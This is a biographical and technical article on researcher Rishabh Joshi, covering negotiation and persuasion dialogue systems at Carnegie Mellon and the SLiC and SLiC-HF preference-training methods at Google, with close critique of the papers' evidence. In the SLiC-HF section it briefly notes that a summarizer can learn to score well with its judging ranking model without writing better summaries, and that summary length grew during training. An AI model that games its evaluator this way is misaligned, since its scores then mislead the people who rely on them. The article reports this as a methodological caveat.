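# Rishabh Joshi: from dialogue research at Carnegie Mellon to language-model alignment at Google DeepMind

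## Education, jobs and current role: what the CV and staff pages show

Rishabh Joshi is a research engineer who works on training language models to favour the answers people prefer. Joshi earned an undergraduate degree in computer science in India, studied negotiation and persuasion in dialogue as a master's student at Carnegie Mellon University, and joined Google in October 2021. There they co-wrote a series of papers on learning from human preferences. One introduced SLiC-HF, a simpler alternative to the dominant training method at the time. Joshi is also listed as a contributor to Google's Gemini models.

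Training from preferences strongly influences how a chatbot behaves, such as how closely it follows an instruction or how it words a refusal. The engineers who do this work seldom become known outside the field, and they publish in groups, sometimes of a dozen people and sometimes of thousands. Joshi's career is a fair example. The evidence for it comes from CVs and staff pages, the experiments in the papers, and the author lists. The CVs and staff pages are good sources for dates and job titles, but less so for what Joshi did in each job.

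### Training from preferences, in brief

A language model is a program that learns to predict text and can then write answers, summaries or dialogue. It first learns from a very large general body of text. All later training is called post-training, and it usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers.

Good examples are hard to produce, and for many tasks people find it easier to recognise a good answer than to write one. For example, a user asks for a summary of a news article, the model writes two versions, and a rater marks the second as better. That judgement is a piece of preference data, a record of which of two or more answers to the same prompt a rater preferred. From many such records, another model, the reward model, learns to score any single answer, including ones no rater has seen.

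In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Early RLHF relied on proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that needs several large models running at once and a lot of tuning. Preference optimization is a broader term for methods that train a language model to favour preferred answers, often with a simpler procedure than PPO. The distinction between the two terms is loose in practice, and Joshi lists them on a CV as a single item, "RLHF / preference optimization".

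### From Pilani to Pittsburgh

That CV, a PDF on Joshi's personal website, is the main source for the career dates. The newest paper on it appeared in May 2024, and two papers from September 2024 are missing, so Joshi probably last revised it in mid-2024.

Joshi finished a bachelor's degree in computer science at the Birla Institute of Technology and Science (BITS) in Pilani, India, in June 2018. In the summer of 2016 they interned at the Indian Institute of Remote Sensing, part of India's space agency, where they wrote core software for storing and analysing large sets of earth-observation data. A year later they interned at Samsung, where they built testing tools for 5G networks.

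Joshi turned to language research with an undergraduate thesis, written between January and July 2018 under Partha Talukdar at the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. The thesis was on relation extraction, the task of picking facts out of sentences, such as who founded a company. Joshi worked on the "distantly supervised" version, in which nobody labels the sentences by hand. Instead, a program starts from a fact already in a database and labels sentences that name both the person and the company as expressing it. Because these labels are often wrong, the thesis added side information, meaning further knowledge about the relation and the things it connects, to improve the results. RESIDE, a paper on the method with Joshi as the second of five authors, followed at EMNLP 2018, a leading conference on language processing.

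Joshi was a software engineer at Samsung's research institute in Bangalore from August 2018 to August 2019. (An older web version of the CV lists the start as July 2018.) Joshi's student homepage lists the job under the Voice Intelligence team. Joshi worked on open-domain dialogue (programs that can chat about any subject) and on recognising speakers and their intentions from little training data.

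Joshi then moved to the Language Technologies Institute at Carnegie Mellon, where they were a graduate research assistant from September 2019 and completed a master's degree in August 2021. The CV lists three advisers, Yulia Tsvetkov, Alan Black and Alex Rudnicky. According to the homepage, Black and Tsvetkov jointly supervised Joshi's main project, on negotiation, which led to DialoGraph, a system that models the sequence of moves in a bargaining conversation. With Rudnicky, Joshi worked on keeping open-ended conversations coherent and on a bot that learns to ask better questions. They also joined Carnegie Mellon's Tartan team, which reached the semi-finals of Amazon's Alexa competition for conversational systems. Throughout 2020 Joshi was a teaching assistant for Carolyn Rosé's course on applied machine learning, which had about 100 students in all. Rosé also co-authored the persuasion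 papers from those years.

A smaller student project was more closely related to Joshi's later work at Google. Between September 2020 and January 2021, Joshi worked on summarizing text in several languages with only a few training examples for each. The method used adapters, small modules added to an existing network to avoid retraining all of it. Joshi's older web CV lists multilingual summarization as the specific subject they were working on at the time. Summarization was later the main task used to test the methods in the SLiC papers at Google, so the change from negotiation to preference training was less abrupt than the titles of the best-known papers suggest.

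### Google and the credits for its products

Joshi joined Google in Mountain View, California, as a research engineer in October 2021 and became a senior research engineer in April 2024. His employer's name varies between pages because Google reorganised its laboratories in April 2023. It merged Google Brain, a deep-learning team inside Google Research, with DeepMind, the London laboratory it had bought in 2014, to form Google DeepMind. The CV lists the period up to April 2024 as one job, with the note "Formerly Brain Team".

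Joshi makes some large claims about this period on the CV. They write that they proposed several pieces of research on preference optimization that "ultimately end up in Google's LLMs" (large language models). They describe themselves as a core contributor to post-training for Bard, Search, Gemini and Gemini 1.5, including supervised fine-tuning, reward model training, reinforcement learning from human feedback or preference optimization, and improvements to instruction tuning (fine-tuning on example instructions and good responses). They also report research on self-improving language models and on reinforcement learning at larger scale. They say they helped develop and deploy internal summarization models that several Google products used and that, by their account, performed better than any other model available.

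The product names overlap. Google renamed its Bard chatbot Gemini in February 2024. "Search" on the CV links to the generative search feature that Google announced in May 2023. *Gemini* (2023), the technical report on the first Gemini models, includes a model card (a standard summary of a model's design and uses) that lists both the chatbot and the search feature as applications. Joshi's credits may therefore describe one continuous line of work on successive models used in several products.

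The contributor list in *Gemini* supports part of this account. It has hundreds of names in several tiers and places Joshi among the "Core Contributors", defined as people with "significant impact throughout the project". The tier below, "Contributors", is for people who were only partly involved. Joshi's wording on the CV therefore matches Google's classification, at least for the first Gemini models.

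The same list gives tasks only for the leads. For example, Melvin Johnson led instruction tuning, Amelia Glaese led the work on human data, and Slav Petrov had overall responsibility for post-training. Core contributors are listed by name only, so the list does not connect Joshi with post-training. The order within each tier is random, so Joshi's position is not informative either. The CV entry reads "Gemini Team, Rishabh Joshi", which could make a reader who doesn't know the paper think it has far fewer authors.

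Some indirect evidence supports the post-training claim. Joshi's papers from 2022 onwards deal with post-training, and several co-authors, including Tianqi Liu, Misha Khalman and Mohammad Saleh, are in the same tier of the Gemini list as Joshi. The stages described in the model card also match those on the CV. Google took versions of the model from late in its general training, fine-tuned them on examples, and used the results as the starting point for both the reward model and RLHF. It also adjusted the architecture to allow for reward models with more than one objective. This makes Joshi's account plausible, but the card gives only the general stages, so it does not show that SLiC or any other method from Joshi's papers went into Gemini. The evidence that the research ended up in Google's models is Joshi's own statement.

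The evidence for the other credits varies. The Gemini 1.5 credit rests on Joshi's CV, which lists that model's report among their publications. The claim about the summarization models fits the subject of the early Google papers, but nobody outside the company can check it, because Joshi gives no benchmark, date or model name for "all models available". *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the report on a later generation, names Joshi but confirms even less about the work than the first report did, because it drops the tiers and lists all contributors in random order. According to the report, over 3,000 people took part, including researchers, engineers and operations staff. The listing shows that Google counted Joshi as a contributor, but not whether they, for example, designed a training method or kept the machines running.

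### The current role

Several web pages give outdated information about Joshi's current job. The student homepage still describes Joshi as a master's student. The older web CV dates the Carnegie Mellon assistantship from September 2019 to "now", although it also dates the master's degree to August 2021. Google Research's staff page, *Rishabh Joshi*, gives the job title "Software Engineer at Google Brain", a team that became part of Google DeepMind in 2023.

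The Google page shows the outdated title above the abstract of LiPO, a paper on learning from ranked lists of answers that Joshi and eleven colleagues posted in February 2024, ten months after the merger. The list of publications evidently kept growing while the title stayed the same, so a recent paper on a staff page is poor evidence that the job title beside it is recent. The word "software" in the title also conflicts with the CV, which lists Joshi as a research engineer from his first day at Google, but it may only reflect an internal job category.

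The PDF CV lists Joshi's senior title from April 2024 to the "present", which means about the middle of 2024. *Gemini 2.5*, from July 2025, includes Joshi's name. The last confirmation of the post itself is also from 2025, when Joshi was a senior research engineer at Google DeepMind and worked on RLHF and preference-based optimization in Gemini's post-training. Joshi's page on ML Anthology, a database of machine-learning papers, lists three papers at ICLR 2025, a major conference in the field, but they are weak evidence of where Joshi worked that year because at least two were already in circulation in September 2024.

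A confirmation from 2025 does not establish where Joshi works in December 2026, because many of Google DeepMind's staff have left. Nolan reported in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (2026) that in spring 2023 the laboratory was hiring about twelve researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left, but by summer 2026 it was hiring only about two.

### Stated aims and the list of papers

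Joshi's stated aim at Google DeepMind is to make large language models more helpful, safe and aligned with human values. Almost anyone who works in post-training could say the same, so it reveals little about Joshi's own views. The older web CV lists more personal research interests: how machines can mimic people in cognitive tasks, especially language; building agents that understand language and reason; languages with little training data; and how knowledge spreads through society. Safety and alignment are not among them. Alignment terms first appear in the record with the Google work, although the student papers on persuasion and negotiation already dealt with how people influence one another in conversation.

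Apart from these few lines, the public record is almost entirely papers, all co-authored. It gives no basis for attributing views to Joshi on, for example, how dangerous advanced AI is or how governments should regulate it.

Rishabh Joshi's page on dblp, a large computer science bibliography, listed 32 records in October 2024. Many works appear twice, as a preprint and as a conference or journal paper, so the records cover 20 distinct works. Sixteen of these are also on the CV, and two more are the September 2024 papers, which came out too late to be included.

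The remaining two papers may belong to other people with the same name, so neither is safe evidence about Joshi's career. One is a 2019 conference paper on a recommendation system for players of team video games. Its first author is a Rishabh Joshi, but none of the ten other authors appears in any of the papers on the CV. It is probably by a namesake, since Joshi's CV lists even a fourth-place entry in a contest on detecting propaganda and they would hardly have left out a first-author conference paper. The other is a 2018 preprint on filtering coronary angiograms, X-ray images of the heart's arteries, and its authorship is less clear. Joshi's student homepage mentions university projects in computer vision, so this could be an undergraduate project that they later chose to leave off the CV.

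dblp also has gaps. The reports on Gemini and Gemini 1.5 are missing from its page, as is the Alexa competition paper, and all three are on the CV. ML Anthology counts only nine publications. The CV, with 19, is the best starting point despite its age. With the three ICLR papers and *Gemini 2.5*, the total comes to at least 23 works that one can assign to Joshi with reasonable confidence.

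## Negotiation and persuasion research at Carnegie Mellon

Joshi's main research at Carnegie Mellon was on conversations in which the two sides want different things, such as a buyer and a seller negotiating a price, or someone asking a reluctant person for a donation. The largest project was DialoGraph, a program that plays the seller in an online chat. The publications list on his website also includes student papers on medical text and on cancer misinformation on Twitter.

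### The problem and the data

A chatbot can write fluent sentences and still bargain badly. In *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (2018), He, Chen and colleagues found that a standard neural network struggled to learn strategy and wording at the same time, and tended to agree too easily. So they built a bot that first chose a move, such as proposing $150, and then looked up a suitable sentence.

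The same paper introduced CraigslistBargain, the collection of conversations that DialoGraph was later trained on. The researchers took 1,402 listings from Craigslist's San Francisco Bay Area site, in categories such as cars, phones and furniture, and paid online workers to role-play the sales. Both workers saw the list price, but only the buyer saw a target price, which was 50%, 70% or 90% of the list price. The role-plays produced 6,682 conversations with about nine turns each.

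Two of Joshi's advisers, Alan Black and Yulia Tsvetkov, had already worked on bargaining tactics. *A Dynamic Strategy Coach for Effective Negotiation* (2019), which they co-wrote, describes a program that suggests tactics to human sellers during a chat. The tactics, drawn from negotiation research, included building rapport and offering free delivery. Sellers with the coach made 59% more profit than sellers without it.

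Zhou, Tsvetkov and colleagues then built such tactics into a bot called FeHED, described in *Augmenting Non-Collaborative Dialog Systems with Explicit Semantic and Strategic Dialog History* (2019). It tracked the conversation with a finite-state machine, a set of states with a probability for each possible next move. The states showed the order of the moves, but not which earlier move had influenced a later one. FeHED was the best published system when Joshi worked on DialoGraph.

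### How DialoGraph works

*DIALOGRAPH* (Joshi, Balachandran and colleagues, 2021) replaced the state machine with a graph, a network of points joined by arrows. Joshi was the first of five authors, and the code is in Joshi's GitHub account. The second author, Vidhisha Balachandran, also worked with Joshi on a later paper about keyphrases. The third, Shikhar Vashishth, had been first author of RESIDE, the paper from Joshi's time in Bangalore.

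Before training, a set of rules labels every utterance in the data with a dialogue act, such as a greeting or a counter-offer, and with any of 21 negotiation strategies that apply. For example, if a buyer chats about a brother who broke the old bike kit and then offers $10, the labels include talking about family, being informal and proposing a price. Some of these labels are strategies only in a loose sense, and the most common one only records words such as "I" and "my".

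At each turn, the system works as follows:

1. BERT, an early language model that turns text into lists of numbers, encodes each utterance. A recurrent network, which reads a sequence in order and keeps a running summary, combines the utterances into a summary of the conversation.
2. Each strategy in each utterance becomes a point, or node, in the graph. If the seller builds rapport in the second utterance and again in the fourth, that makes two nodes. Arrows run from every node to all the nodes in later utterances. An average graph has 21 nodes and 308 arrows.
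3. A graph attention network updates each node by mixing in information from the nodes that point to it. It learns how much weight to give each arrow.
4. A pooling step groups nodes that play similar roles, keeps the highest-ranked groups and repeats the process on the smaller graph. The result is a summary of the strategies so far. (Partha Talukdar, who supervised Joshi's undergraduate thesis, co-wrote the paper that introduced this pooling method.)
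5. The strategy summary predicts which strategies will come next. Each strategy gets its own probability, and the system selects those above 50%. A second graph does the same for dialogue acts.
6. Another recurrent network writes the reply word by word, using the summaries of the conversation, the strategies and the dialogue acts. It writes prices as fractions of the list price, so $35 for a $40 item is 0.875.

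The reply depends on the strategy summary but not directly on the predicted strategies. The system can therefore predict one strategy and write a sentence that uses another.

Training minimises a loss, a number that measures how wrong the system is. The joint loss adds up four errors:

L = L(reply) + α L(strategies) + β L(act) + γ L(outcome)

The first term is the error in predicting the human's next words. The second and third are the errors in predicting the next strategies and the next dialogue act. The fourth is the error in predicting how good the final price will be for the seller, in five classes from worst to best. The weights α, β and γ set how much each extra term counts, and their final values were 1, 10 and 10. The strategy term also gives more weight to rare strategies, because otherwise the system could do well by never predicting them.

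None of the four terms rewards a high price. The system learns to predict the outcome of a sale, but its replies imitate the people in the data, including those who bargained badly.

### Results and their limits

The main measure of bargaining success is the sale-price ratio:

(sale price − buyer's target) / (list price − buyer's target)

If an item lists at $40 and the buyer's target is $28, a sale at $34 scores (34 − 28) / (40 − 28) = 0.5. A sale at the list price scores 1, one at the buyer's target scores 0, and one below the target scores negative.

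Joshi and colleagues compared DialoGraph with four other systems. One ignored strategies, and the others handled them with a recurrent network, the state machine from FeHED, or a Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. All five systems used BERT. The first two columns of results below come from 567 test conversations in CraigslistBargain, and the last two from chats with people.

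| How the system handles strategies | Strategy micro F1 | Outcome accuracy | Rated natural (1–5) | Sale-price ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | – | 35.2% | 4.50 | −2.13 |
| Recurrent network | 26.7 | 47.9% | 3.36 | −3.68 |
| State machine (FeHED) | 25.6 | 42.3% | 3.70 | 0.25 |
| Transformer | 32.1 | 53.7% | 3.70 | −0.07 |
| Graph (DialoGraph) | 34.1 | 53.1% | 3.75 | 0.49 |

F1 is a score out of 100 that falls when a system predicts strategies that did not occur or misses ones that did. Micro F1 pools all the predictions, so common strategies count most. DialoGraph was clearly better than FeHED on this measure and slightly better than the Transformer. When every strategy counted equally, the Transformer scored 26.3 and DialoGraph 26.1. The two also predicted the outcome almost equally well, while guessing would be right about 20% of the time. The tests on recorded conversations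 therefore support modelling strategies with a powerful network, but they give little reason to prefer a graph to a Transformer.

Another experiment removed parts of DialoGraph one after another and measured how closely its replies matched the meaning of the human ones. The score fell from 27.4 to 26.8 without the strategies, to 26.3 without the dialogue acts as well, and to 22.7 without all three once BERT was also removed. BERT, which every system in the comparison shared, therefore affected the score more than the strategies and dialogue acts together.

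The main evidence for the graph comes from the chats with people. Online workers each played the buyer with one bot and then rated it. On the $40 item above, DialoGraph's average ratio would mean a price of about $34, compared with $31 for FeHED and $27 for the Transformer. The system that ignored strategies was rated by far the most natural, but on average it sold for much less than the buyer's target. It gave short, generic answers such as "Yes it is", which sound human but don't justify a price.

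This human test was small, with 90 conversations, about 20 per system. Joshi and colleagues describe DialoGraph's lead in price as statistically significant, but they report only averages, with no measure of how much results varied between chats. The ratio can vary a lot even at the same sale price. Selling the $40 item for $28 scores 0.4 when the buyer's target is $20 but −2 when the target is $36. A few sales like the second could pull down an average over 20 chats. FeHED's results also differed between studies. Zhou and colleagues reported a sale price of 0.84 for it in their own test with human buyers, although they may have calculated it differently.

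The sample chats in the paper show some of DialoGraph's weaknesses. In one, the bot is selling a tyre kit listed at $40 and lowers its price in small steps while offering delivery or pick-up. It then agrees to the buyer's $36 but enters a formal offer of $37.20. In another chat about the same kit, it greets the buyer as someone interested in "my apartment".

The measure of success also reflects only the seller's interests. A perfect score means the person chatting with the bot paid the full list price.

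### How newer language models bargain

Language models have become far more capable since 2021, and this has helped them bargain. *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025) found that models with higher scores on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming usually got better prices. Size alone is a less reliable predictor of success. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compared buyers built on open models with between 4 billion and a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and the larger ones did not necessarily do better.

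Giving in too easily was still a problem for language models in early 2026. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) reports 15,000 negotiations among five leading models. A cautious buyer that made large concessions got the smallest share of the gains and closed the fewest deals. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), Oh, Aghazada and colleagues tested models in nine settings, including monopoly and deception, and found that the models lacked strategic depth. Prompts and training based on human preferences improved them substantially.

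The largest improvements came from rewarding the result directly, which DialoGraph's loss does not do. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 30-billion-parameter model as a seller. The seller's share of the available gains rose from 0.05 to 0.70, the proportion of negotiations ending in a deal rose from 35.5% to 82.8%, and sales below cost fell from 14.8% of cases to zero. The reward came from the deal itself, so nobody had to label strategies first. This weakens the case for using DialoGraph's labels to get better prices. Their remaining advantage is that people can read them, which was DialoGraph's other main claim.

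### Do the attention weights explain the bot?

Joshi and colleagues present DialoGraph as interpretable because the weight on each arrow seems to show which earlier strategies influenced a later one. In their examples, strategies used before the first price proposal had very little weight after it. Earlier research on human negotiators also found a change of style at that point. In one chat, the seller's informal tone seemed to depend on the buyer's positive tone in the previous turn.

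Researchers disagree about whether attention weights can support such readings. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if the weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of which words matter, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They tested recurrent networks on tasks such as judging film reviews and answering questions, and neither condition held consistently. In one negative review, the word "waste" had the highest weight, but randomly shuffling the weights typically changed the model's output, a score between 0 and 1, by only 0.006.

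Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what counts as an explanation, and that a fair test has to consider the whole model. Alternative attention weights can sometimes produce the same prediction, but these did poorly on a simple diagnostic test. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the earlier experiments had not shown attention to be useless as an explanation.

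*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) described the question as still contested in July 2026. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) distinguishes plausible explanations, which make sense to an expert, from faithful ones, which identify what the model really uses. To show that an explanation is faithful, researchers have to change something inside the model and see whether its behaviour changes.

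By this standard, DialoGraph's explanations are plausible, but nobody has shown that they are faithful. Their match with earlier negotiation research makes them more believable as descriptions of how people bargain, but it does not show how the model chose its next move. Joshi and colleagues removed the strategies as a whole but report no test of removing single arrows. They also rescaled the weights so that the strongest arrow into each node scores 1 and the weakest 0, which can make small differences look large.

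Some evidence supports using attention weights to explain the predictions of graph networks in particular. *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* (2024) found that the weights can explain predictions well after an adjustment for the paths that information takes through the network's layers. DialoGraph's published interpretations predate that method and do not include the adjustment.

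Joshi and Balachandran took a different approach to interpretability in *Unsupervised Keyphrase Extraction via Interpretable Neural Networks* (2022), which they led jointly. They and their colleagues trained a model to predict a document's topic, estimated how much each noun phrase contributed to the prediction, and chose the phrases that contributed as the key phrases. This beat earlier methods on three of four datasets, by an average of about 0.8 F1 points. The evaluation compared the chosen phrases with ones that people had marked as important, so it too is better evidence that the explanations are plausible than that they are faithful.

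### Face, resistance and small talk

Joshi's other conversation papers at Carnegie Mellon use the same method as DialoGraph. Researchers decide which features of a conversation matter, turn those judgements into labels, and train a model to predict them. DialoGraph applies the labels with rules, while in the persuasion papers the researchers labelled the conversations by hand. The keyphrase paper differs because it deals with documents and took many of its topic labels from an automatic method. The preference data that Joshi later used at Google also turns human judgements into something a model can learn, but the judgement is a simpler one about which answer is better.

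Ritam Dutt led both persuasion papers, and Carolyn Rosé was the senior author. The persuasion conversations came from an existing collection in which one online worker tries to persuade another to give part of their pay to the charity Save the Children. *Keeping Up Appearances* (Dutt, Joshi and Rosé, 2020) studied "face", a term from politeness theory for a person's public self-image. A compliment raises the listener's face, and a criticism attacks it. Two of the three authors labelled 296 conversations with eight kinds of such acts. Their agreement was high, at 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The resulting model reached an F1 of 0.60 out of 1 for identifying the acts and 0.67 for predicting whether the person would donate. When persuaders praised the charity or themselves, the model's estimate of the chance of a donation tended to fall. This correlation does not show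 that praise puts donors off.

*RESPER* (Dutt, Sinha and colleagues, 2021) examines how people resist persuasion. Joshi was the third of eight authors. The team labelled seven ways of resisting, such as doubting the charity, stalling or flatly refusing, in 530 donation chats and 800 conversations from CraigslistBargain. The resistance of the person being asked predicted the outcome slightly better than the persuader's tactics did (F1 of 0.62 versus 0.59). In the bargaining chats, the buyer's resistance predicted the price much better than the seller's did (0.62 versus 0.46). DialoGraph's list of strategies was designed around what helps sellers, so it may have left out some of the most important moves.

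Neither persuasion paper names the authors who did the labelling, so Joshi's share of that work is unknown.

Tartan, Carnegie Mellon's entry in Amazon's Alexa competition, only had to keep people talking, not negotiate a price or secure a donation. In *Tartan*, Chen, Chi and colleagues describe a two-level system in which a general manager handles greetings and changes of subject, and seven smaller bots each cover a topic such as music, food or work. The team labelled 500 examples by hand for each bot and trained a topic detector that was right 87% of the time. They also read the last five turns of 30 conversations to find out why people left. Most did so because Tartan misunderstood what they wanted, either by getting the topic wrong or by failing to follow up on something it had just said.

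## Training summarizers on human preferences: the SLiC experiments at Google

Joshi's early papers at Google were about programs that write summaries. Like DialoGraph, a summarizer usually learns by imitation, from one human-written summary per article, called the reference. This teaches it to give plausible summaries a high probability. But the training data doesn't include better and worse summaries of the same article, so the model isn't directly trained to rank them.

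### SLiC: ranking a model's own summaries

The weakness shows up when a model searches for its best summary. Beam search, a standard method, extends several partial summaries at once and outputs the most probable finished one. Past a certain width, a wider search produces worse summaries even though it considers more candidates, because the most probable summary is often not the best. Engineers had worked around the problem by correcting for length and restricting repeated phrases.

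Zhao, Khalman and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrating Sequence likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation*, proposed to fix the probabilities themselves. Joshi was the third of six authors, and the paper appeared at ICLR 2023. The method, sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), adds a stage after supervised fine-tuning (SFT):

1. The fine-tuned model writes several candidate summaries for each article in its training data.
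2. A similarity score compares each candidate with the reference. It uses the numbers that the model itself computes to represent words in context, and it matches stretches of one, two, four and eight tokens (words or pieces of words).
3. Training takes pairs of candidates and raises the probability of the more similar one relative to the other, until the gap reaches a set margin.
4. A second term in the loss keeps the model close to its fine-tuned version.

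Zhao and colleagues measured the results mainly with ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with the reference. On four summarization datasets, most versions of SLiC raised the average score by 3% to 5%. They also tried a loss that used each candidate's similarity to the reference, but using only the order of the candidates worked better. The calibrated model no longer needed the patches. Without the length correction, it lost about 0.1% of its ROUGE score, while the ordinary model lost about 5%.

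The gains held for models from 50 million to 2 billion parameters but varied by dataset. The largest model's single-word ROUGE score rose from 44.3 to 48.0 on CNN and Daily Mail articles, but only from 49.6 to 49.8 on XSum, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. That model matched or beat the best published results on eight datasets, including some for other tasks such as writing questions. On XSum it equalled a model with 268 billion parameters.

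Joshi was again third author on *Calibrating Likelihoods towards Consistency in Summarization Models* (Zablotskaia, Khalman and colleagues, 2023), which ranked candidate summaries by another model's estimate of whether the article supported them. On XSum, the share of summaries that raters found factual rose from 67% to 85%. On some other datasets, strong settings produced long, repetitive summaries, so the team added a term to control length.

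### SLiC-HF: human preference instead of similarity

Similarity to a reference summary is a useful training target only if the reference is good. Many references come from the web, and in several studies people preferred summaries from RLHF models to the references. In *SLiC-HF* (2023), Zhao, Joshi and colleagues therefore replaced similarity with human preference. Joshi was the second of six authors.

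The data came from an OpenAI team led by Nisan Stiennon, which had used RLHF with PPO to train summarizers in 2020. It includes about 117,000 long Reddit posts for SFT, each with the writer's own short summary, marked "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). It also includes 64,000 human preferences between summaries written by other models. One aim of the Google experiments was to test whether a new model could learn from preferences collected for other models, since collecting new ones is expensive.

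For each pair of summaries, SLiC-HF minimises this loss:

max(0, δ − log P(y⁺) + log P(y⁻)) − λ log P(y_ref)

Here y⁺ is the better summary, y⁻ is the worse one, and P is the probability that the model assigns to a whole summary of the post. The logarithm of a probability is negative, and it is closer to zero for more probable summaries. The margin δ, which was 1 in the experiments, sets how far the log probability of y⁺ should exceed that of y⁻.

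Suppose the better summary has a log-probability of −20.0 and the worse one −20.4. The better one is then about 1.5 times as probable, and the part of the loss before λ is 1 + 20.0 − 20.4 = 0.6. Training widens the gap between the two log-probabilities. Once the gap reaches 1, for example at −19.7 and −20.7, the better summary is about 2.7 times as probable and this part of the loss is zero. The pair then has no further influence unless the gap falls below 1 again.

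This part of the loss depends only on the gap between the two log-probabilities, so values of −30 and −31 would also give zero, even though the model would then be very unlikely to write either summary. The λ term counters this by rewarding a high probability for y_ref, a chosen good summary that is either the human reference or the model's own best candidate. PPO training usually keeps the model near its starting point with a penalty that requires a second copy of the SFT model, which SLiC-HF does not need.

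### Where the pairs come from

Zhao and colleagues tested two sources of pairs. The "direct" version takes them straight from the 64,000 human preferences. It needs no other model and is almost as simple to run as SFT.

Its weakness was that the summaries kept getting longer throughout training, even though the loss fell as expected. Zhao and colleagues suspected that this happened because other models had written the summaries in the training data, and some may be very unlike what the Google model would write. The model could then learn to rank such pairs correctly while training had little effect on its own output. They did not test this explanation separately. To get a usable model, they chose a version saved during training, when the summaries had grown only moderately longer.

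In the "sample-rank" version, the SFT model generates eight summaries of each post. A ranking model trained on the human preferences takes the post and two of the summaries and outputs "A" or "B" to pick one. The eight summaries go through a knockout tournament, whose seven comparisons give seven training pairs. Training on these pairs, which consist of the model's own text, converged reliably.

Sample-rank can also use a reward model, which scores a summary by the probability of the answer "Good" rather than "Bad". The ranking model matched human raters' preferences on 73.2% of unseen pairs of summaries, and the reward model on 71.3%. Zhao and colleagues had expected this difference because the raters, like the ranking model, compared summaries in pairs.

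The table shows results for a model with 770 million parameters. The automatic win rate is the share of posts for which the ranking model chose the new summary over the human reference.

| Training | Average words | Automatic win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (human reference) | 27.1 | 50% |
| SFT | 23.6 | 45.0% |
| SFT, then more SFT on summaries that raters preferred | 31.2 | 51.7% |
| SFT, then more SFT on the best of eight candidates | 28.3 | 65.4% |
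| SLiC-HF, direct | 41.0 | 82.9% |
| SLiC-HF, sample-rank with reward model | 38.4 | 82.4% |
| SLiC-HF, sample-rank with ranking model | 38.0 | 86.2% |

Learning from comparisons between better and worse summaries helped much more than imitating good ones. But the SLiC-HF summaries were also about ten words longer than those from the best imitation method, which could explain part of the difference. A summarization model with 11 billion parameters reached 96.1%, but sampling 64 candidates instead of eight made almost no difference.

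### What the human raters preferred

Two tests with paid online raters provide stronger evidence. For each of 100 posts in one test, three raters compared four summaries. They chose the SLiC-HF summary as best 73% of the time, the human reference 13%, and the SFT and best-of-eight models 5% each. The other 4% had no clear winner. SLiC-HF also had the highest average quality score, 3.82 out of 5, and stayed ahead of the other two models among summaries of similar length.

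The other test compared the 770-million-parameter SLiC-HF model with OpenAI's 6-billion-parameter RLHF model. Raters preferred SLiC-HF by 66% to 34%. This is the paper's most striking result, but several features of the test weaken it.

Length again complicates the comparison, because the SLiC-HF summaries averaged 36.9 words and OpenAI's 33.0. When Zhao and colleagues compared summaries of similar length, the two systems were roughly equal. They included this check because OpenAI's training had also made summaries longer, and Stiennon's team had controlled for it in the same way. A longer summary can be better because it contains more information, so the raters were not necessarily wrong to prefer SLiC-HF's. But Zhao and colleagues write in their introduction that the method "outperforms RLHF" on this task, which is true only without the length control. Their description of SLiC-HF in the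 conclusion as a "competitive alternative" fits the evidence better.

SLiC-HF clearly beat OpenAI's system only when it was trained with a ranking model. The version trained with a reward model, as OpenAI's system was, won by 56% to 44%, which was not statistically significant. Google's SFT model had beaten OpenAI's SFT model by the same score before either had any preference training, and that difference was not significant either. The test therefore gives no evidence that SLiC-HF improved a model more than PPO did when both used a reward model. The win with the ranking model may still count in favour of SLiC-HF, which needs only the order of two summaries and can use a ranking model as it is, while PPO normally needs a score for each summary.

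The automatic win rates have a different problem, because the ranking model that calculated them had also picked the training pairs for the top-scoring version. A summarizer can learn to score higher with a particular ranking model without writing better summaries. Zhao and colleagues used the ranking model because Stiennon's team had found that such models match human preferences better than ROUGE does. They checked selected results with people, but not the larger model's 96.1%. The other rows of the table suggest that the bias is limited. The direct version scored 82.9% with training pairs that the ranking model had not picked, although the ranking model had helped to choose which saved version to test.

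Google did not train its own PPO system. Zhao and colleagues explain that PPO is difficult to implement and tune correctly, so they used the summaries that OpenAI had already published. This avoided the risk of beating a badly tuned copy, but it meant that the two systems differed in architecture and starting model as well as training method. The judge used to train the small SLiC-HF model was also larger than OpenAI's reward model, with 11 billion parameters against 6 billion. Comparing only the summarizers, at 770 million and 6 billion parameters, therefore leaves out the largest model involved. A test of the method alone would have trained the same T5 model (the open Google model used here) with both SLiC-HF and PPO.

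### The saving in memory

The claim that SLiC-HF is simpler has stronger support. OpenAI's PPO set-up used four models of the same size during training: the summarizer, a copy of the SFT model, the reward model, and a value model that estimates how good an unfinished summary will turn out to be. SLiC-HF does its ranking before this stage and then needs only the summarizer, so the weights take up about a quarter of the memory.

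Sample-rank still requires generating and judging many summaries, about 800,000 compared with a million for PPO, but it can generate them in parallel on many computers because they all come from one unchanging model. PPO updates the model after each batch and has to finish that update before generating the next. Zhao and colleagues inferred the time savings from the design of the two methods and report no timed runs. Sample-rank also requires training and running a ranking model, which was about 14 times the size of the summarizer, though this happens at a different stage, and only the direct version avoids it.

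### SLiC-HF in recent comparisons

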